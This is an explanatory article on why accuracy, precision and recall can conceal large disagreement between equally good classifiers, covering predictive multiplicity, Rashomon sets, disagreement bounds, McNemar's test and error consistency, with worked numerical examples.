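# Why accuracy, precision and recall hide disagreement between equally good models

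## What a confusion matrix records

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two groups, such as malignant and benign tumours, loan applicants likely and unlikely to default, or spam and ordinary email. Developers usually judge a classifier by testing it on cases whose true group they already know and counting how often it is right. The figures they report most often are accuracy, precision and recall, which all come from one small table, the confusion matrix. Several models built for the same task often have nearly the same figures, and sometimes exactly the same ones. But two models with identical tables can give opposite answers about many of the same people, so it can matter which one a hospital or bank uses, even though the tables give no reason to prefer either.

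Most classifiers produce a score for each case, often an estimate of the probability that the case belongs to the group of interest, which by convention is called the positive class. Someone then picks a threshold, and every case that scores at or above it counts as positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, and a patient above it is a candidate for more extensive surgery. This threshold reflects a judgement about harm, because a surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

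Developers evaluate a model at a given threshold on a test set, which contains cases with known answers that they kept out of the training data. Each case has a true class and a predicted class, so there are four possible outcomes. A positive case that the model flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. A negative case that it flags is a false positive, and one that it does not flag is a true negative. The confusion matrix counts the cases of each kind. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, on 894 women, the counts were 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives.

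Rounder numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Take a test set of 1,000 cases, 200 of them positive, and a model with this matrix:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actually positive** | 150 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| **Actually negative** | 50 false positives (FP) | 750 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

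Some authors put the predicted classes in the rows and the true classes in the columns, as Labatut and Cherifi (2011) do in *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, so a reader has to check the layout before comparing two published tables. The formulas are the same either way:

- Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, is (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
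- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is TP / (TP + FP) = 150 / 200 = 75%.
- Recall, the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 150 / 200 = 75%.

Medical writers usually call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". The two are equal here only because the model makes as many false positives as false negatives. With 150 false positives instead of 50, recall would stay at 75% and precision would fall to 50%.

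A confusion matrix describes a model at one threshold, and the same model can have a very different matrix at another. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applies five thresholds to one set of scores for 2,000 constructed cases, a tenth of them positive. From the lowest threshold to the highest, recall fell from 95% to 78% and precision rose from about 35% to 70%.

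### Accuracy when positives are rare

Accuracy is the most natural of the three scores, and on its own it can badly mislead. The reason shows up when the formula is rearranged. Write π for the share of cases that are positive (the prevalence) and call the share of negative cases that the model correctly leaves alone its specificity. Then

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity.

In the example this gives 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 93.75% = 90%. Recall has a weight of only one fifth. If 1% of the cases were positive, its weight would be one hundredth, and missing every positive case would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

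*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) describes the tornado predictions that John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published in 1884. They covered three months and the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Of his 2,803 predictions, 2,708 were correct, a success rate of over 96%. But only 51 of the 2,803 occasions brought a tornado. Finley predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and missed 23 others. A critic named Gilbert soon pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 98.2% of occasions. Finley was nonetheless a skilled forecaster. His 28 correct tornado predictions were about fifteen times as many as he could have expected from issuing 100 warnings at random.

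Accuracy can also rank a useless rule above a modern screening model. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test set of 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A rule that calls every case negative has an accuracy of 99.0% on it. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has an accuracy of only 94.9%, because it also raises 495 false alarms. In machine learning, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) raised this objection in a conference paper, *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*.

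Precision and recall deal with the problem by leaving out the true negatives. Gilbert's first idea, in 1884, was to base any measure of a forecaster on two ratios: the share of tornado warnings that came true and the share of tornadoes that the forecaster had warned of. These are now called precision and recall, and for Finley they are 28% and about 55%. The names come from the study of document search, where nearly every item in a collection is irrelevant to any one request. The textbook chapter *Evaluation* traces them to a list of measurable qualities of a search system that Cleverdon drew up in 1966. The rule that never flags anything has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no flagged cases to divide by.

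Precision depends on the make-up of the test set. Baygin and colleagues held recall at 80% and specificity at 90% and varied only the share of positive cases. Precision was 88.9% when half the cases were positive and 0.8% when one in a thousand was. Precision therefore reflects both the model and the population, so comparing two models by precision is fair only if both were tested on the same cases.

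### Three scores from four counts

On a fixed test set, the number of positive cases is the same for every model, so precision and recall are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix if both are above zero. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 test cases are positive. A recall of 75% means 150 true positives and 50 false negatives. A precision of 75% then means that the model flagged 200 cases, 50 of them wrongly. The remaining 750 cases are true negatives, so accuracy is 90%. Any two models with the same precision and recall on this test set therefore have the same count in every cell of the matrix.

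Baygin and colleagues list 22 measures computed from a confusion matrix, including the F1 score (a blend of precision and recall) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between true and predicted classes). Some work better than others when positives are rare, but all 22 use only the matrix's four counts, so two models with the same counts get the same value on every measure.

A confusion matrix doesn't record which cases a model got right or wrong. It reduces 1,000 rows, each with a case, its true class and the model's prediction, to four totals. If a second model catches one of the 50 positive cases that the first one missed, and misses one that the first one caught, no total changes, though two people have received different answers. There are more than 10<sup>127</sup> ways to choose which 50 of the 200 positive cases a model misses and which 50 of the 800 negative cases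 it wrongly flags, and all of them give the matrix above. Almost none of those patterns would come from a model that anyone could train, and the number of errors limits how far any two of them can differ. Still, the totals alone give very little information about which cases a model gets wrong.

### Choosing a model and auditing one

This matters differently for the two uses of these scores. The first use is choosing among candidate models. Labatut and Cherifi describe the usual routine, in which developers draw a training set, build several classifiers with different algorithms or settings, compare them on test data, and use the one with the highest score on everyone else. This works well when one candidate is clearly ahead, but often none is. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of model to predict loan default from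 a dataset released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, had an accuracy of 69.7%. The other six, which ranged from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, fell between 72.0% and 73.8%. Each model's accuracy varied by two or three points from one portion of the test data to another, which is more than the 1.8-point range among those six, so their order is weak evidence of which would do best on new applicants.

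The second job is auditing, in which a regulator, customer or internal reviewer judges whether an existing model is good enough, possibly without comparing it to others. Accuracy figures are a standard part of the evidence. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it, to document the expected level of accuracy for national authorities. The provider must also tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, what accuracy to expect and by what metrics. Unlike a developer choosing between tied candidates, an auditor with one model's matrix may not know that other models would have scored as well.

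### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had noticed such ties long before the FICO experiment. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points to a 1989 book by McCullagh and Nelder, who warned that data will often support several models almost equally. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named the "Rashomon effect" after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident agree on the facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. He used the term for cases where one class of models contains many different models with about the same minimum error rate.

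Breiman's main example was a regression in which the best five-variable equation must be chosen from 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable appeared in more than one of them, so each implied a different explanation of the outcome. He also saw this with other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times, changing only its random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

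Breiman was worried about explanation. If equally accurate models disagree about which variables matter, an analyst shouldn't infer how nature works from any one of them. A person affected by a decision is more concerned with the prediction itself, which the Rashomon effect may or may not change, since two models can rely on different variables and still classify every case alike. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) named the more troubling situation, in which the predictions differ. They define predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that give conflicting predictions for the same case, where competing models are those whose scores are within a stated tolerance of each other. Their example is a defendant whom one model predicts will reoffend and another, equally accurate, predicts will not. They suggest that a court might do better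 to ignore the prediction for that person, or not to use the model at all.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which concerns whether a prediction matches the truth, from predictive multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model would have predicted something else. A patient's prediction can be wrong without any multiplicity, when every competing model makes the same mistake. It can also be correct but depend on the choice of model, when half of the competing models would have got it wrong.

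## How models with the same matrix can predict differently

A confusion matrix counts one model's answers, so comparing two matrices can't show which cases the models disagree on. That requires comparing their predictions case by case. Suppose models A and B both have the matrix from the 1,000-case example: 150 true positives, 50 false negatives, 50 false positives and 750 true negatives. Each case belongs to one of eight groups, depending on its true class, whether A is right and whether B is right. The counts in these groups make up a joint table.

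### The joint table

Suppose A catches x of the 50 positive cases that B misses. A then misses the other 50 − x. Since A also misses 50 positives in all, B must catch the other x of A's misses. Each model therefore gets x positives right that the other gets wrong. By the same reasoning, each model gets some number y of negatives right that the other gets wrong.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Total |
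|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive cases** | 150 − x | x | x | 50 − x | 200 |
| **Negative cases** | 750 − y | y | y | 50 − y | 800 |

Adding up cells gives back each model's matrix. For example, A's true positives are the positives that both models catch plus those that only A catches, which is (150 − x) + x = 150. Every x and y cancels in the other sums too, so both models have the same matrix whether x and y are 0 or 50.

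The two confusion matrices leave only x and y undetermined in the joint table. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) points out that a confusion matrix with a fixed total has three degrees of freedom, because three of its counts determine the fourth. The joint table has eight cells and a fixed total, so it has seven. A's matrix supplies three of these, and B's supplies two more, since both models are tested on the same number of positive cases. The remaining two are x and y.

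The models disagree on 2x + 2y cases. The number x can't be larger than the number of positives each model misses, nor larger than the number each one catches, and similar limits apply to y. For any two models with the same matrix on n cases, the disagreement rate therefore lies between 0 and

2 × (min(FN, TP) + min(FP, TN)) / n.

In the example, the two models can disagree on at most 2 × (50 + 50) / 1,000, or 20%, of cases. Each model flags 200 cases. At this maximum, 100 of the cases are flagged by both models, all of them true positives, and each model flags another 100 that the other does not.

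The range can be much wider for a model in medical use. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, made 20 false negatives and 164 false positives among 894 women. Another model with the same matrix could classify up to 2 × (20 + 164) = 368 of them differently, or 41%. Most of these women have benign tumours, and the choice of model would determine whether they became candidates for more extensive surgery. We can't tell from the matrix whether anyone could train such a model.

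### How accuracy limits disagreement

Models don't need identical matrices to be close competitors, so it helps to have a limit that depends only on accuracy. Marx and colleagues proved one for binary classifiers. The reasoning is short. When there are only two possible answers and two models give different ones, exactly one of the models is wrong. Every disagreement is therefore an error by A or an error by B, and never both. If A's error rate is e<sub>A</sub>, B's is e<sub>B</sub>, and both err together on a share w of the cases, then

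disagreement rate = e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub> − 2w.

The disagreement rate between models A and B is at most e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub>, the sum of their error rates. If A is the baseline and B is a competing model, then e<sub>B</sub> is by definition at most e<sub>A</sub> + ε, where ε is the error tolerance, so the disagreement rate is at most 2e<sub>A</sub> + ε. This limit applies to every competing model, including the one that disagrees most with the baseline, so it also applies to the discrepancy.

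Marx and colleagues use the triangle inequality to limit how often two models can disagree. They treat the true classes, the baseline's predictions and the competitor's predictions as the corners of a triangle, and measure the distance between two corners by the number of cases on which they differ. Each model's distance from the true classes is then its number of errors. Since no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together, the models can disagree on at most as many cases as their errors added together. They must also disagree on at least as many cases as the difference between their error counts. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. If the better model corrects some of the other's mistakes and makes no new ones, they disagree on 1% of cases. If they never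 err on the same case, they disagree on 19%.

Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. Two models that are each right 99% of the time can differ on at most 2% of cases, while two that are right 65% of the time could differ on 70%. Marx and colleagues conclude that developers should measure disagreement from the best baseline they can find, because a weak baseline allows more of it. But actual disagreement can be far below the limit. Their model for predicting rearrest had a training error of 32.7%, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the limit was 66.4%. The largest disagreement they found was 17%.

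The limit also applies only to the cases on which someone measured the errors. If the error rate is higher among the people a model is used on, the limit is higher for them. The limit differs between groups within one test set. In the 1,000-case example the overall limit is 20%, but each model is wrong on 25% of the positives and 6.25% of the negatives, so two such models can disagree on up to half of the positives and an eighth of the negatives.

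### More than two classes

With three or more possible answers, two models can disagree and both be wrong. The disagreement rate still can't exceed e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub>, because at most one of two different answers is right, so every disagreement involves at least one error. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this for any number of classes in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They add that models with imperfect accuracy can also agree on every prediction, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the disagreement rate.

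With more than two classes, the disagreement rate is e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub> − w − s, where w is again the share of cases on which both models are wrong and s is the share on which both give the same wrong answer. With two classes, s always equals w, so this reduces to the earlier formula.

Suppose two models sort 1,000 photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and both misclassify the same 100 photographs of cats and get the rest right. A calls the first 50 dogs and the last 50 foxes, and B does the reverse. The models have the same accuracy and the same confusion matrix, and they err on the same photographs, but they disagree about all 100 of them. Two binary classifiers that erred on the same cases would agree on every case. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point by dividing the possible inputs into four regions,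 by whether each model is right or wrong. The models must agree where both are right and disagree where only one is right, but they may do either where both are wrong.

Language models answering multiple-choice questions often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmark tests, and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on a test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both sets of results, s is a large part of w but not all of it.

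### Rare positives

When positive cases are rare, the disagreement rate can be as misleading as accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, and two models each have 50% precision and 50% recall. Each model catches 50 positives, misses the other 50 and raises 50 false alarms. That leaves 9,850 true negatives, so accuracy is 99%. By the formula for identical matrices, the models can disagree on at most 2 × (50 + 50) / 10,000 = 2% of cases.

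But each model flags 100 cases, and the two lists may have no cases in common. A can catch half of the positives and B the other half, while their false alarms fall on different people. If investigators follow up the flagged cases as suspected fraud, switching models replaces every case on their list. The 98% of cases on which the models agree are then all negatives that neither flagged.

If two models each catch more than half of the positives, the lists of cases they flag must share some positives. If each catches half or fewer, the lists can be completely different, however precise the models are. For example, if there are 100 positives, two models with 50% recall and 100% precision could each flag 50 of them with no overlap. Finley's tornado predictions had a recall of about 55%, just above that threshold. Another forecaster with his exact record would have had to share only 5 of his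 100 tornado warnings, although the two could have disagreed on no more than 7% of occasions. A tester checking models for rare events therefore needs the overlap between the lists as well as the overall disagreement rate.

### Many models at once

The limit of twice the error rate applies to pairs of models. A larger set can disagree on far more cases. In the 1,000-case example, sixteen models are enough to produce disagreement on every case.

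Suppose sixteen models classify the same 800 negative and 200 positive cases. The negatives are divided into 16 blocks of 50, and each model wrongly flags a different block. The positives are divided into four blocks of 50, and a different four models miss each block. Every model then has 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, so all sixteen have the same matrix. Any two of them disagree on either 10% or 20% of the cases, which is within the limit. But all sixteen never agree on any case, because exactly one model flags each negative case and exactly four miss each positive case. Whichever model is the baseline, its discrepancy is 20% and its ambiguity, the share of cases whose prediction at least one competing model would change, is 100%.

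It takes at least 16 models for every one of the 800 negatives to be wrongly flagged by at least one of them. Fifteen models, at 50 each, could wrongly flag at most 750, leaving at least 50 that every model called negative.

This example is extreme because the models' mistakes are spread so evenly that a majority vote among the sixteen would be right on every case. Real models tend to find the same cases hard, so voting helps much less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The sixteen models show how much models with identical matrices can disagree, but finding out how much real ones do requires searching for competing models.

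### Equally good models from one simple class

One might object that nobody would ever train two models whose errors were arranged so awkwardly. Marx and colleagues answer this with a small constructed dataset of 100 points and the simplest common type of model, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Each point has two features that are either 0 or 1. Four such classifiers tie for the highest accuracy:

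| Features | Points | True class | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | negative | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | 25 | positive | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | positive | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 | negative | + | − | − | − |

Each of these classifiers labels three of the four groups correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, and no linear classifier does better. Any two of the classifiers disagree on 50 of the 100 points.

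Precision and recall separate some of these classifiers. Classifier 1 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, while classifier 2 has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%, so a developer who cared mainly about missed cases would have reason to choose classifier 1. But classifiers 1 and 4 both have 50 true positives, no false negatives, 25 false positives and 25 true negatives, and they give opposite answers about all 50 negative points. Two models with this matrix can't disagree more than that, yet both are the best of their kind. Choosing between them means choosing which 25 negative points to flag wrongly, and no score computed from the matrix can guide that choice.

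A more flexible rule that flags a point when exactly one of its features is 1 would classify all 100 points correctly. So the disagreement here comes from restricting the models to linear ones, and the confusion matrices don't show it.

### Why other scores from the matrix cannot help

F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient and the other scores built from a confusion matrix use only its four counts, so classifiers 1 and 4 get the same value on each score. Weighting false negatives more heavily than false positives still gives them equal scores, because classifier 1 has as many of each error as classifier 4.

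Measures that use every threshold have the same limitation. The ROC curve, for instance, plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Suppose one model gives two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and a second model swaps the two scores but is otherwise identical. Both models have the same matrix at every threshold, and so the same ROC curve, but at a threshold of 0.5 they give opposite predictions for each of these cases.

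A larger test set makes the estimates of accuracy, precision and recall more reliable, but the range of possible disagreement stays the same share of the cases. To find the actual disagreement, a tester needs the individual predictions behind each count. *MLMC* (2025), a paper about a tool for comparing classifiers, reports that the experts who advised on the tool's design asked to see which instances the classifiers labelled differently, since two classifiers with similar average scores could label the same instances differently.

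### McNemar's paired test

McNemar's test looks more promising, because it does use both models' results on each case. The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947. Half a century later Dietterich recommended it for comparing two classifiers on one test set, as *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recounts. Let b be the number of cases that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. The test statistic is

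(b − c)² / (b + c).

A large value is evidence that one model is more accurate than the other. The null hypothesis is that, when exactly one model is right, it is equally likely to be either. Then b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A new method succeeds on 8 tasks where the old one fails and fails on 1 where the old one succeeds. Both succeed on 7 and both fail on 4. Nine fair coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The 11 tasks on which the methods had the same result don't affect this calculation.

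The test is limited because it treats the number of disagreements as given and measures only how they divide between the models. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explicitly holds b + c fixed under the null hypothesis. Two models with the same accuracy always have b equal to c, so the statistic is zero whenever they disagree. In the 1,000-case example, it is zero whether each model is right on one case that the other gets wrong or on 100 such cases.

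Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, tested McNemar's statistic and other coefficients on tables of two raters' answers. McNemar's statistic was zero both for a table in which the raters agreed on 180 of 200 cases and for one in which they disagreed on 180 of 200.

McNemar's statistic can differ greatly when the amount of disagreement is nearly the same. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared two automated methods of judging whether a language model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. The judges disagreed on 543 cases involving one type of hint and on 573 involving another. The 543 cases split 313 to 230, giving a statistic of 12.7, while the 573 split 432 to 141, giving 147.8. Young also reports how often the judges agreed, which readers interested in individual cases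 need to know.

McNemar's test is suited to comparing two models' accuracy, but a result of "no significant difference" does not mean that the models are interchangeable. For binary classifiers, the disagreement rate is (b + c) / n, and anyone who has run the test already has all three numbers.

### How much disagreement to expect by chance

A disagreement rate is easier to interpret next to the rate that two unrelated models with the same scores would have. Suppose that A's and B's errors are independent within each class, so that knowing A missed a positive case says nothing about whether B missed it. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) sets out the probabilities of each combination of answers under this assumption. The probability that A flags a case and B does not is

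π × recall<sub>A</sub> × (1 − recall<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity<sub>A</sub>) × specificity<sub>B</sub>,

where π is the prevalence and specificity is the share of negatives that a model correctly leaves alone. In the 1,000-case example this is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0625 × 0.9375, or about 8.4%. The reverse combination is equally likely, so the models would disagree on about 17% of cases, not far below the maximum of 20%.

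If we ignore the classes and assume that errors are independent over the whole test set, two models that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. This is slightly higher than the class-by-class figure because both models have a higher error rate on positive cases (25%) than on negative ones (6.25%), which makes their mistakes coincide a little more often. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) warns that confusing independence within each class with independence over the whole test set leads to wrong estimates of error rates.

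### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned the comparison with chance into a score called error consistency. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Let c<sub>obs</sub> be the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let c<sub>exp</sub> be the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, which is p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) for accuracies p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>. Error consistency is

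κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>).

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right. A score of 1 means that the models err on the same cases, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative score means that they overlap less. For two binary classifiers with 90% accuracy, c<sub>exp</sub> is 0.82 and the score is 1 − d/0.18, where d is the disagreement rate. Both models in each pair below have the 1,000-case matrix.

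| Relation between the two models' errors | Cases with different predictions | Flagged cases in common, of 200 | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Half the same in each class | 100 | 150 | 0.44 |
| Independent within each class | about 169 | about 116 | 0.06 |
| None the same | 200 | 100 | −0.11 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the score for two models of equal accuracy as the share of results that one copies from the other. If model B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the cases, and is right or wrong at random on the rest with the same accuracy as A, error consistency equals the share copied. A pair with a score of 0.44 therefore behaves as if one model had copied 44% of its results from the other.

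In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, networks with different designs made very similar mistakes. The highest score between two networks was 0.79, for a 121-layer network and an 18-layer one. People were less consistent with one another than the networks were, and networks and people were barely more consistent than chance. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average score was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The high consistency between networks suggests that competing models will usually disagree much less often than chance would predict, but two binary classifiers with 90% accuracy and a score of 0.79 would still give different answers on nearly 4% of cases.

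Error consistency should be read alongside the models' accuracies. If only one model is perfect, the score is zero however good the other is, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Bounds derived by Geirhos and colleagues show that models of equal accuracy can have any score from −1 to 1 only at 50% accuracy, although Klein and colleagues write that this is true of equally accurate models in general. At 90% accuracy, the lowest possible score is −0.11, because models that make so few errors would rarely share them even by chance.

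Silveira and Siqueira object to kappa more broadly. In one of their tables, two raters both say yes on 180 of 200 cases, differ on the other 20 and never both say no. Kappa is −0.05 although the raters agree 90% of the time, which they count as a failure of the measure. The result makes sense, though, if the raters are two models and "yes" means a correct answer. Each model then makes ten mistakes and none of them coincide, so the errors overlap less than chance predicts. The objection does show why a tester shouldn't report error consistency without the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate is the share of people who would receive a different answer, and error consistency measures whether the models tend to fail on the same people.

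When there are more than two classes, error consistency has the further weakness of counting two different wrong answers as agreement. The two models that sorted cats, dogs and foxes would get a perfect score because they failed on the same photographs, although they gave different answers for 100 of them. Xu and colleagues therefore add a separate score, misclassification agreement, which measures how often two models choose the same wrong class when both are wrong, corrected for chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score, CAPA, which distinguishes matching from differing wrong answers by comparing the models' answers, and can also use their probabilities.

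Probabilities matter even with only two classes. With a 50% threshold, two models that give a case probabilities of 49% and 51% count as disagreeing, while two that give it 51% and 99% count as agreeing. When CAPA uses only the final answers to a two-class problem, it equals error consistency.

Small test sets make all these comparisons less certain. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. With a true score of 0.5 and 400 cases, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, and wider for models with very high or very low accuracy. They also reanalysed published comparisons of vision models and found that many of the reported differences in consistency with people were too small to distinguish from noise.

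## When two models count as equally good

In a passage that Rudin quotes, Breiman wrote of models with "about the same minimum error rate" but did not say how close the rates had to be. Anyone measuring disagreement has to choose a limit first, because a looser one admits more models and usually more conflicting predictions.

### The Rashomon set

Marx and colleagues define the set of competing models by four choices. A developer picks a model class H, such as all linear classifiers on certain features; a score, here the error rate R; a baseline model h<sub>0</sub>, the one that would go into use; and an error tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

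{ h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h<sub>0</sub>) + ε }.

If the baseline errs on 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the class with an error rate of 11% or less is a competing model. Marx and colleagues use the most accurate model in the class as the baseline and count errors on the training data, which is reasonable for simple linear models. With more flexible models, a tester needs to count errors on cases the models haven't seen.

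Changing any of the four choices can change which models count as equally good. With linear classifiers and a tolerance of zero, the 100-point dataset in the previous section has four tied models. If the class also includes the rule that flags a point when exactly one feature is 1, that rule becomes the baseline because it makes no errors. No linear classifier then qualifies unless the tolerance is at least 25 percentage points.

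*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) sets the tolerance as a proportion of the baseline model's error rate, so a 10% tolerance lets the error rate rise from 10% to 11%, but only from 1% to 1.1%. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses no baseline and puts two models in the same set if their scores are close enough. These pairwise comparisons can conflict. With a one-point tolerance, a model at 90.0% is close to one at 90.8%, which is close to one at 91.6%, but the first and last are too far apart. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline avoids this problem.

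### Why the tolerance should exceed zero

Models can have exactly equal scores and still disagree, as the four linear classifiers do, but a tolerance of zero is too strict for most purposes. A test set is only a sample of the cases a model will handle, so the model that scores best on it may not be the best in use. Suppose model A would be right on 90.5% of all future cases and model B on 90%, and they disagree on 10%. On a random test set of 1,000 cases, B will score higher than A about 30% of the time, and a developer with zero tolerance would then discard the better model.

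Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the Rashomon set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. To estimate this tolerance, they suggest using confidence intervals for performance on new cases, or theoretical bounds on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data.

A small lead of one model over another can mean little. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* trained 50 copies of each of four neural networks on each of five medical imaging datasets, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. Copies that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose a model, often did worse than others on the test images. The copy whose settings the researchers had tuned was no better than the rest.

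### Sampling error in one score

How wide the tolerance should be depends partly on the size of the test set. If a model is right on a share p of n cases, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, this is 0.95 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, each way. A fixed tolerance of one point, which *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* describes as a typical ad hoc choice, is about half that margin.

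That paper instead uses a statistical framework from Paes, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in which a model qualifies if the 95% interval around its error rate overlaps the best model's interval. The resulting limits vary widely. On 156 test images of breast ultrasounds, the best copy of one network, ResNet50, had an error rate of 9.6%, and copies with error rates up to 21.8% qualified. On 8,825 abdominal CT images, the best copy of another network, ConvNeXt, had an error rate of 4.0%, and the limit was 4.9%. Only 2 of the 1,000 models in the experiment fell outside their limits.

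A tolerance of twelve points mostly reflects how small the ultrasound test set was. Failing to show that one model is worse than another is weak evidence that they are equally good, so a developer with a test set this small needs more cases before drawing conclusions about multiplicity.

### The standard error of a difference

Comparing two separate intervals is also inefficient, because both models classify the same cases. If a test set happens to contain many hard cases, both scores fall, and the gap between them may hardly change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the error of the gap itself. Give each case a value of 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap in accuracy, (b − c)/n, where b and c are the counts from McNemar's test. Their variance is (b + c)/n minus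 the square of the gap. When the models are nearly equal in accuracy, the squared gap is tiny, so

standard error of the gap ≈ √(d / n), where d = (b + c)/n.

For two binary models, d is the disagreement rate. With more than two classes, d leaves out cases where the models give different wrong answers.

A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. On 1,000 cases, that means about 2.8 points when the models disagree on 20% of cases and 0.9 points when they disagree on 2%. A real gap must be larger than this for a test to have a good chance of detecting it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) puts the gap a test will detect 80% of the time at about 2.8 standard errors.

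| Disagreement rate | Smallest significant gap on 1,000 cases | Gap detected 80% of the time on 1,000 cases | Cases needed to detect a one-point gap 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | about 1,570 |
| 10% | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | about 7,850 |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | about 15,700 |

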